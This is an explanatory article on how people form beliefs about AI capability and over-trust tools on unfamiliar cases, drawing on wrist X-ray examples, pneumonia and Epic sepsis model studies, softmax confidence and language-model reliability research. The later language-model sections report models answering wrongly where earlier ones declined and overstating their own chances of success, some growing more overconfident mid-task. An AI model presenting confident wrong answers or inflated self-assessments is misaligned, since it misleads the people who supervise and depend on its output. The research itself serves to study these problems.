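# Human mental models of AI capability and over-trust on unfamiliar cases

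## What a mental model of an AI system is, and when a case is unfamiliar to it

A mental model of an AI system is a person's working belief about what the system can do, how it behaves and when it fails. Anyone who supervises such a system relies on one, because there would be little point in using the system if they had to check every output from scratch. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, studied these beliefs in cockpits and process plants long before hospitals used machine learning. The research now also covers radiologists who read scans with detection software, drivers, recruiters and people who put questions to language models. The practical question is whether supervisors can use their mental model to judge when to set the system's answer aside. This is hardest on cases unlike the ones the system learned from, where it is often less accurate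 and where supervisors may have learned nothing useful from months of good experience with it.

Suppose an emergency physician works at a hospital that sees almost only adults. For eight months she has read wrist X-rays with a tool that draws a box around suspected fractures, and it has been right nearly every time she could check. Then a nine-year-old comes in after a fall. The developers trained the tool on adult wrists, but a child's bones still have growth plates, bands of cartilage near the ends that show on an X-ray as dark lines and can be mistaken for fractures. The tool draws a box on the child's X-ray that looks just like the ones it draws on adult X-rays.

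A system's *training distribution* is the range of cases in the data it learned from and how often each occurs. The adult wrists were *in-distribution*, or familiar, cases, while the child's wrist is an *out-of-distribution*, or unfamiliar, case. A case that is unfamiliar to the tool may still be familiar to people. Staff at a children's hospital, for example, see such wrists all day. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, give the example of a model that predicts reoffending and has learned only from older defendants. Younger defendants are out-of-distribution for the model, even though judges are familiar with them. Familiarity is also a matter of degree. If the training data included a few children among thousands of adults, a child's wrist would be rare rather than absent.

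If the physician believes the tool is as reliable on this wrist as on the others, that belief is *over-trust*. If the box is wrong and she puts a cast on a healthy arm because of it, her behaviour is *over-reliance*, which means following a system's output when it is wrong. Her particular mistake is a *commission error*, acting on wrong advice. If the tool had drawn no box over a real fracture and she had sent the child home for that reason, she would have made an *omission error*, failing to act because the system gave no prompt. *Under-reliance* is rejecting an output that is right.

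Two kinds of error could lead her to the needless cast. She might only glance at the image, when eight months earlier she would have studied it. This is *automation complacency*, checking a system less than its real error rate warrants. Or she might study the image, notice that the line runs just where a growth plate should be, and follow the box anyway. This is *automation bias*, giving automated advice more weight than the other evidence justifies. The hospital could try to help her with an *out-of-distribution detector*, which scores how unlike the training data an input is and flags it if the score is above some threshold. It could also have the software withhold the box and pass the X-ray to her without an AI answer, which is called *deferral*. The goal is for her to have *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with the tool's actual reliability, case by case.

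### Knowing how often a system errs and knowing where

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) formally defines the relevant part of a mental model. For an input x and the system's output h(x), the *error boundary* is a function f that assigns "true" to the pair (x, h(x)) if the output is the correct action for that input and "false" if it is not. (The decision boundary is the line at which the system's answer switches, for example from "fracture" to "no fracture".) The person's mental model is a second function, m, which marks the inputs on which she trusts the system to be correct. She accepts a wrong answer when m is true and f is false, and rejects a right one when m is false and f is true.

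The two functions may use different information. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who decides, with advice from a classifier, whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient programme. The doctor may know that the patient does not take the prescribed medicine, which the electronic record omits, while the classifier may draw on recent test results and trends. Two patients who differ in the classifier's data can then look identical to the doctor, and the classifier's errors will seem random to her. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a true-or-false m is also a simplification. A fuller model would hold a probability and take the system's stated confidence into account. People learn the boundary between cases a system gets right and cases it gets wrong by trial and error, and they learn it more easily when it is simple.

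A belief about overall accuracy is much less useful, because it can only justify following the tool on every case or on none. Suppose, using invented figures, that the wrist tool reads 1,000 X-rays. It is right on 912 of the 950 adult X-rays (96%) and 30 of the 50 child X-rays (60%), which makes 942 correct answers, or about 94%. The physician alone would be right on 80% of either group. If she knows only that the tool is right 94% of the time, she should follow it on every X-ray, including the children's, where she would be more accurate on her own.

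If she knew instead that the errors cluster in children, she would follow the tool on adults and rely on her own reading for the rest. She would then be right on 912 adults and 40 children, or 952 cases in all, and would misread 10 children instead of 20. Her belief about the average was already accurate, so a more precise figure would not have helped any of them.

However, the error boundary differs from the edge of the training distribution. In these figures, 38 of the tool's 58 errors fall on adults, and it is right about 30 of the 50 children. Unfamiliarity suggests that the odds of an error have changed. A physician who rejected every answer on these unfamiliar cases, without a better reading of her own, would be under-relying on the tool for those 30 children.

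### Agreement, and what it hides

Researchers usually measure reliance by comparing the person's decision with the system's advice, and then with the correct answer. Liu and colleagues set out the four possible results in a table, restated here in the terms used above.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person agrees | Appropriate agreement | Over-reliance |
| Person disagrees | Under-reliance | Appropriate disagreement |

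Liu and colleagues label the two faulty cells "overtrust" and "undertrust". The cells record behaviour, though, and a physician with a full waiting room may follow advice that she doubts, so the words for behaviour fit better. Each fault has its own rate:

- over-reliance = P(agree | AI wrong), the share of the system's wrong answers that the person accepts;
- under-reliance = P(disagree | AI right), the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

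The denominators differ, and the difference is large for an accurate system. For example, a tool might be right on 90 of 100 X-rays and wrong on 10, and three physicians might each agree with it on exactly 90.

| Physician | Agrees when AI is right (of 90) | Agrees when AI is wrong (of 10) | Overall agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
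| B | 85 | 5 | 90% | 50% | 6% | 90% |
| C | 80 | 10 | 90% | 100% | 11% | 80% |

An auditor with only the agreement rate could not tell these people apart. Physician A catches every error. Physician C catches none, overrules the tool ten times when it was right, and ends up less accurate than the tool would have been unaided. (The last column assumes a yes-or-no question, so that disagreeing with a wrong answer gives the right one.)

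Pooling can also hide differences in the over-reliance rate. Suppose that, of the 58 errors in the thousand X-rays, a physician accepts 8 of the 38 on adults and all 20 on children. Her over-reliance rate is 48% overall, but 21% on the familiar adult cases and 100% on the unfamiliar child cases, where the tool is weakest.

The table ignores what the person would have decided without the system. A physician who would have seen a fracture in that growth plate anyway is counted as over-reliant, even though the box changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found the field divided over this. Ten studies used the four-cell approach. Another ten used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which require the person to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. One measures whether people who began wrong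 switched when the AI was right, and the other measures whether people who began right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. The remaining two studies tried to measure the system's influence on the decision, whether good or bad. Figures for "over-reliance" from different experiments are therefore not always comparable. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people rather than professionals.

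Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise the deeper objection that the usual definition of over-reliance depends on hindsight. Given the wrist tool's 96% accuracy on adults, a physician who follows it on every adult is making the right decision, yet all 38 of its errors on adults count toward her over-reliance rate. The definition can also lead to contradictory conclusions. When a human-AI team does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, the human has apparently relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers who apply the standard table to such results often trace the loss mainly to wrong advice that people accepted, and so report over-reliance.

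Guo and colleagues instead start from cases where the person's own judgement and the AI's recommendation differ. The *reliance level* is the probability that the person's final decision in these cases follows the AI. They compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always chooses the option with the better expected result. They divide the person's shortfall from this ideal into *reliance loss*, which comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases.

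Suppose, for example, that a physician and an AI tool disagree on 100 X-rays, 80 of adults and 20 of children. The tool is right on 70 of the adults and 5 of the children, and the physician is right on the rest. The ideal decision-maker sides with the tool on every adult and with the physician on every child, which gives a reliance level of 80% and 85 correct decisions. Always siding with the tool would give 75, so knowing where it fails adds ten correct decisions. Suppose the real physician also sides with the tool 80% of the time, but equally often for adults and children. She can expect 58 correct decisions on the adults and 7 on the children, or 65 in all. Her reliance loss is zero because she relies on the tool as often as the ideal decision-maker does. Her discrimination loss is 20 correct decisions, twice what knowing where the tool fails could have added, and she would have made ten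 more correct decisions by always siding with the tool.

This is the most exact statement available of why a belief about average accuracy is not enough, but it is hard to apply because an experimenter needs the person's unaided answer to every case and a good estimate of the odds. An experimenter can calculate the two conditional rates from just a record of advice, decisions and outcomes, and most experiments report something close to them. These rates are safe enough to use if readers don't take an over-reliance rate above zero as proof of carelessness.

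### Trust that fits the case

People rely on a system partly because they trust it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the system, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and the person's confidence in her own skill can all prevent the intention from becoming behaviour, so a questionnaire about trust is a weak substitute for watching what people do.

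Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust fits a system's real capability. *Calibration* is the match between the levels of trust and capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the physician is 95% confident in the tool for an adult wrist and 90% for a child's, while its accuracy is 96% and 60%, her resolution is poor because a large drop in capability produces hardly any drop in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A person with high functional specificity might trust the tool's fracture boxes but doubt its measurements of bone angle. High temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability as they happen, including changes caused by a new situation.

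A physician who trusts the tool at 94% for every case is perfectly calibrated to its average accuracy, but her trust lacks the other two properties, and the child is harmed as a result. Trust that is calibrated case by case therefore requires more than calibration as Lee and See define it.

In their account, people base trust on information about a system's *performance* (what it has done so far), its *process* (how it works) and its *purpose* (why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended). Eight months of correct boxes on adult wrists are evidence about the system's performance on adults, but not on children. No one told the physician that the designers had adults in mind. That fact concerns purpose, and knowing it could have alerted her to the problem before the first child arrived.

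### The older problem of the human in reserve

Lee and See took part of their framework from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 described four ways people relate to automation. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions, roughly the complacency and automation bias in the wrist example. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. If 5 patients in 1,000 have the condition and the alarm goes off wrongly for 5% of the healthy patients, staff will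 answer about 50 false alarms for every 5 true ones and may soon stop answering. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the people who still work with it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the people who operate automated process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, including monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over is hard because it usually means that something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than average, but automation has removed the routine work through which operators build and keep their skill. Monitoring is also hard, because people do it poorly once a system has run acceptably for a long time. The operator also has to judge whether the system is working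 properly, even though the plant installed it because it does the work better than the operator.

An unfamiliar case puts the emergency physician in much the same position. The tool has taken over the easy wrist cases, and nothing warns her when one among hundreds needs her judgement. Bainbridge saw that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The wrist tool does not, because its box looks the same around a child's growth plate as around an adult's fracture.

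## How AI accuracy drops on unfamiliar cases without a visible sign

Systems that learn from data rarely fail as obviously as Bainbridge wanted, and much of the reason lies in how developers train and test them. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its average error on the training cases is small. With n cases, inputs x₁ to xₙ and correct answers y₁ to yₙ, training reduces this quantity:

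average error = (1/n) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is the model's output for case i, and L is a penalty for errors. If children make up 1% of the cases, they supply only 1% of the terms in the sum. If there are no children, the sum stays the same whatever the model does with a child's wrist. Developers then usually test the model on cases set aside from the same collection. Those cases lack children too, so the test result doesn't reveal how the model performs on them.

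### Why a rule that worked stops working

The simplest change is a change in the mix of inputs, which researchers call *covariate shift*. The correct answer for any given X-ray stays the same, but the proportions of different kinds of X-ray change, or new kinds appear. The invented wrist tool was right on 96% of adults and 60% of children, so its overall accuracy was 94% at a hospital where one patient in twenty was a child. At a hospital where half the patients are children, the same tool would be right on 78%.

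In *concept shift*, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same input can have a different correct answer. Suppose a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, treats an antibiotic order as a warning sign because doctors at the training hospital gave antibiotics only when they suspected an infection. If another hospital gives antibiotics to every patient before surgery, an order there is much weaker evidence of sepsis. The records may look ordinary, so even a detector for unfamiliar inputs could miss the change.

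Differences between new cases and the training data also build up over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its earlier performance implied.

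A model can also rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that accompanied the right answer in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) discusses a possible example involving pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by putting a tube in the chest. In one large collection, many of the X-rays that show the condition therefore also show a tube, which is easier to detect than the collapse. A model that relied on tubes would do well on other X-rays from that collection, but in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated, it could miss the people who need a tube.

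### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia model would work outside the hospitals it was trained on. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained a standard image-recognition network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested it on new patients from the same hospitals and on patients from elsewhere. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

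The Mount Sinai model scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 at NIH. The NIH model scored 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Both also scored slightly lower in Indiana than at their own hospitals, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to distinguish those drops from chance. The model trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 in Indiana.

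The joint model's AUC of 0.931 overstated its performance even at the two hospitals that supplied the data. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", against 1% of NIH's, so a model could do well on the combined data just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the X-rays by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

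The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, but most single regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the hospital. Another network could tell every time whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

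To test whether such clues affected the diagnosis, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new patients from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
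| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict the diagnosis, the model did about equally well at home and in Indiana. When the hospital was a strong clue, only the home score rose. A developer who had only the home scores would have picked the model in the last row, which did worst in Indiana. There were few Indiana cases, so the order of the Indiana scores is uncertain (0.641 could plausibly be anything from 0.55 to 0.73), but in all four unequal sets the gap between home and Indiana was too large to be explained by chance.

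This experiment is better evidence of a shortcut than the drops between Mount Sinai and NIH, which could partly reflect different labels. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labeled positive even if the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues also note that a model can do better at a new hospital than at the one where it was trained, for example if the new hospital's test cases are clearer.

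Accuracy can also drop within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays from one set of patients and 0.67 on X-rays that the same institution collected from a second set over a partly later period.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns staff about sepsis. The first version was trained on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

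In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis during their stay, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case.

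The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 was only partly due to the Michigan patients being new to the model, because the Michigan team also measured performance differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. A model that detects a doctor's suspicion can score well by Epic's measure and still be of little help to the doctor, who already suspects sepsis.

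Later tests gave widely different results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. When only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert was counted, the model caught 14.7% of cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Over the whole hospital stay, the figures were about 41% and 31%, but half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. The patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and had low incomes. Ostermayer and colleagues think accuracy suffered because this population differed from the one Epic used, but they didn't test that explanation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of the model's first version ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to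 0.83 across published validations.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, whereas hospitals train the second on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The second version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first, and its AUC was higher at every site. Local training may explain some of this improvement, but every site had trained the model locally, so the study can't separate that effect from the effects of Epic's other changes. Clinicians were also seeing the new alerts, which may have inflated the result by prompting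 some of the orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

The same score from the second version still meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarm threshold on the 0–100 scale had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. At those thresholds, 13% of the flagged encounters at Michigan involved sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does worse where patients are more complex and develop sepsis later in their stay. A nurse who moved from Emory to Michigan would see the same kind of number on the screen, but what she had learned about a score of 30 would mislead her.

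### How a confidence score stays near 1

Many classifiers also give a probability with each answer, and one might expect it to fall when a case is strange. The usual way to calculate it is the *softmax* function. The network first gives each possible answer k a raw score zₖ, which can be any number, and softmax turns these scores into values that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With only two answers, "fracture" (F) and "no fracture" (N), this simplifies to

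p(F) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_F − z_N)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 6 and 1 give a probability of 0.993 for a fracture, and so do scores of −1 and −6. If an unfamiliar image produced unusually low scores for both answers, the probability would not show it. The formula also has no option for "neither", so if the tool were given a photograph of a shoe, it would still divide a total probability of 1 between fracture and no fracture.

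The probability can even rise as a case gets stranger. Suppose a model measures only the darkness x of the darkest line across the bone, and training has set the gap z_F − z_N to 4(x − 1). In the adult training images, x ranged from 0 to 2. A line with x = 1 gets a probability of 0.5, and the darkest line in the training data gets 0.982. If a child's growth plate measures 4, the gap is 12 and the probability is 0.999994. The model is most confident about a line unlike any in its training data because the formula gives higher confidence to cases farther from the decision boundary, and the growth plate is farther from it than any training image.

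Real image networks use far more measurements, but many are made of straight-line pieces joined together, and beyond the last join the gap between two scores can keep growing in the same way. An unfamiliar image may instead land near the decision boundary and get a probability close to 0.5, which is a useful warning. But a high probability gives little reassurance unless the case resembles the training data.

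Adjusting a model's predicted probabilities to match the real frequencies at one hospital doesn't make them match at another. Zech and colleagues compared predicted with actual pneumonia rates using a calibration slope, for which 1 is ideal. The slope was 0.047 when they applied the Mount Sinai model to NIH patients and 10.4 when they applied the NIH model to Mount Sinai patients.

### Language models and the limits of a user's guess

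A hospital can ask a vendor which patients a tool learned from, but someone using a large language model usually can't find out whether its training text contained anything like their question, because the text is enormous and few developers publish it in full. The user may assume that a system that can do hard things can also do easy ones, a rule that works with people.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested that rule on 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models from 2020 to 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting data. The researchers rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100 according to how often people expected an average person to fail it. They sorted the models' answers into correct, incorrect and *avoidant*, which covers refusals and replies that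 don't answer the question.

The models were right less often on items that people find harder, but Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty low enough for the models to be reliably correct. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, and it came close to perfect only on the easier science questions. No LLaMA model got 60% right on the easiest items of any task. They also describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", and then get the answer right when the user types the sum in symbols.

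The newer models also avoided fewer questions, and many of the answers that replaced the refusals were wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured this as the share of all failures (incorrect plus avoidant responses) that are incorrect. In an invented example, an early model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a later one answers 60 correctly, avoids 2 and gets 38 wrong. The later model answers twice as many questions correctly, but the incorrect share of its failures is 95%, up from 29%. Its answers are hardly more likely to be right (60 of 98, against 30 of 50), and users get 38 wrong answers instead of 20. Unlike a refusal, a wrong answer isn't recognizable as a failure until someone checks it.

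Checking didn't make up for this. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark the models' answers, they rarely accepted wrong answers on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify, but did so more often on the other items. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own field.

A model may be able to predict its own errors even when users can't. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't. A supervisor could therefore send the lowest-rated tasks to a person, even if all the ratings are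 too high.

In a second experiment, researchers offered models nine programming contracts, one at a time, with a dollar for each success and a dollar's penalty for each failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could solve about half of them, and told the model the result of each contract it accepted. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned to accept fewer contracts and earned more as a result, although they got only slightly better at telling which contracts they could fulfil.

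In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models report their confidence after every step of longer software tasks. They expected the estimates to improve as the models worked. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better than the others.

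It is unclear whether this holds for models released in 2026, because the newest ones in these experiments, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from late 2025. Zhou and colleagues left out reasoning models and models that hand work to other software, so their error rates on sums and anagrams are a poor guide to current systems. Even if newer models are more accurate, their remaining errors could be just as hard to foresee. Barkan and colleagues found that on single tasks, overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. Until someone repeats the tests on 2026 models, supervisors have no good reason to assume that these models' confidence in their own work is justified.

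### What the overseer sees

A junior doctor who had never read a child's wrist X-ray might hesitate, ask the patient's age or call a colleague, and any of these could prompt her supervisor to look more closely. The wrist tool gives no such signs because it runs the same calculations on every image and takes about the same time on each. The sepsis model puts a number from 0 to 100 in the patient's record whether or not the patient resembles those in its training data. A language model can give a wrong answer in the same fluent, helpful tone as a right one. A reasoning model may take longer over some questions, but the answer can still be right or wrong after a long wait.

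## How people judge what an AI can do from what they have seen of it

A tool's output looks much the same on familiar and unfamiliar cases, so a supervisor has to judge it by other evidence, usually its earlier answers. She sees how it handles some cases, infers how it would handle others, and decides where to rely on it. The inference is the risky step, because the cases she has seen are never quite the same as the ones she has to decide about. The emergency physician had seen the wrist tool succeed on hundreds of adults, and it was not careless to conclude from this that the tool could read wrists in general.

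### Generalising from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the name *human generalisation function* for the way a person gets from the answers she has seen to beliefs about the answers she hasn't. Let b(x | f) be her belief, before she has seen anything, that model f will answer question x correctly. She then sees its answer to a different question, x′, and her belief becomes b(x | x′, f). The difference is what she has inferred about x from one observation:

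Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

The researchers collected 18,972 examples of such inferences online, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test sets for language models. The questions covered subjects including law, literature, mathematics and logic puzzles. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate, so in later rounds the researchers favoured pairs that were more likely to change it.

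People's inferences were fairly regular. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether seeing one answer would change a person's belief about another question. It reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. It also predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%). A correct answer about a television sitcom barely changed what people expected in arithmetic, but a wrong answer in chemistry lowered their expectations for a question about metabolism.

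People don't conclude from one good answer that a model can do everything, and this restraint offers some protection. They go wrong when questions seem related to them but are unrelated for the model, such as questions about an adult's wrist and a child's. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked which players had swapped positions in one football puzzle but got an almost identical puzzle wrong. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would correctly answer the question it failed.

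Such mistakes can make a better model less useful. Developers usually score a model on a fixed set of questions. If p(x) is the share of question x in the set, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))

People who use a general-purpose model choose the questions themselves, however, and they choose partly by what they think it can do. The shares then depend on the model, so the score becomes

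Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of question x among those that people give to model f. An improved model may get more questions right and still score lower if it tempts people to give it questions that it can't answer.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that never make a mistake in arithmetic. The narrow model can do nothing else, while the broad one can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users might give the narrow model only arithmetic but conclude that the broad one can do all mathematics. With ten questions of each kind, the narrow model would get all 10 of its questions right, while the broad one would get 20 of 30 right. The broad model's success rate would be 67%, although it can answer everything that the narrow model can. Whether its users are worse off depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a right answer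 earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, the narrow model scores 10 and the broad one 20 − 10c, so the broad model is worse if c is greater than 1.

To look for this pattern in real models, the researchers estimated how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight models from 2023. A belief b scored b if the model was right and α(1 − b) if it was wrong, and they rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on the model's mistakes. An α of 1 suits someone who would use the model when she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99% sure. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight when α was 1 (0.569, against 0.466 for Alpaca, the lowest) and the lowest when α was 99 (0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca, the highest).

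The reversal is small. At the 99% threshold nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so a score of 0.379 means that people would have given GPT-4 a 62% chance of success, on average, on the questions it got wrong, compared with 61% for Alpaca. These figures are also BERT's predictions for 500 sampled pairs of questions, since the researchers didn't ask people about each model. This is weak evidence that better models mislead people more, but the scores do suggest that people would have given each of the eight models better than even odds of success, on average, on the questions it got wrong.

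### Judging a machine by what people find hard

People may be judging language models as they would judge one another. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe this with an *ability model*. An agent has one level of ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success p(θ, δ) rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A more able agent's relative advantage over a less able one also grows as tasks get harder. Nearly everyone can add 3 and 4, so a right answer is weak evidence of ability, while a right answer to a hard geometry problem is strong evidence. Failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. School test designers use models of this kind to estimate pupils' ability from their answers.

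The reasoning can fail for machines because of what Dreyfuss and Raux call *human projection*, which means treating a task's difficulty for people as a guide to its difficulty for AI. They write the difficulty that a person perceives as

δ̃ = λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A

where δ_H is the difficulty for humans, δ_A is the difficulty for the AI, and λ is the degree of projection. At λ = 1 the person assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI.

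Suppose a doctor tries a chatbot and thinks it equally likely to be strong or weak. She assumes that a strong system would get 80% of rare diagnoses and 98% of simple dose conversions right, and that a weak one would get 20% and 80%. She describes a puzzling patient, and the chatbot correctly diagnoses a rare disease. A strong system would do this four times as often as a weak one, so by Bayes' rule her probability that the chatbot is strong rises from 50% to 80%. The accuracy she expects on dose conversions rises to 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 80%, or about 94%. The table also gives her beliefs after other possible observations.

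| What she has seen | Chance that the chatbot is strong | Expected success on rare diagnoses | Expected success on dose conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 89% |
| Right on a rare diagnosis | 80% | 68% | 94% |
| Right on a dose conversion | 55% | 53% | 90% |
| Wrong on a rare diagnosis | 20% | 32% | 84% |
| Wrong on a dose conversion | 9% | 25% | 82% |

The doctor's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that tasks get harder for machines in the same order as for doctors, from dose conversions up to rare diagnoses. That assumption makes her 94% sure of the chatbot's dose conversions without having seen one. If it really gets only two in three right, she has to check them to find out, and her confidence gives her little reason to check. She could also make the opposite mistake. Seeing one wrong conversion would halve the accuracy she expects on rare diagnoses, so she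 might give up a tool that is good at them.

To test whether people reason like this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT (the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5) 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for adults who took the test online, but it failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard. People asked to predict its performance overestimated it on the easiest problems, where they put its chance of success at around 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they put it at around 65%. When other participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT.

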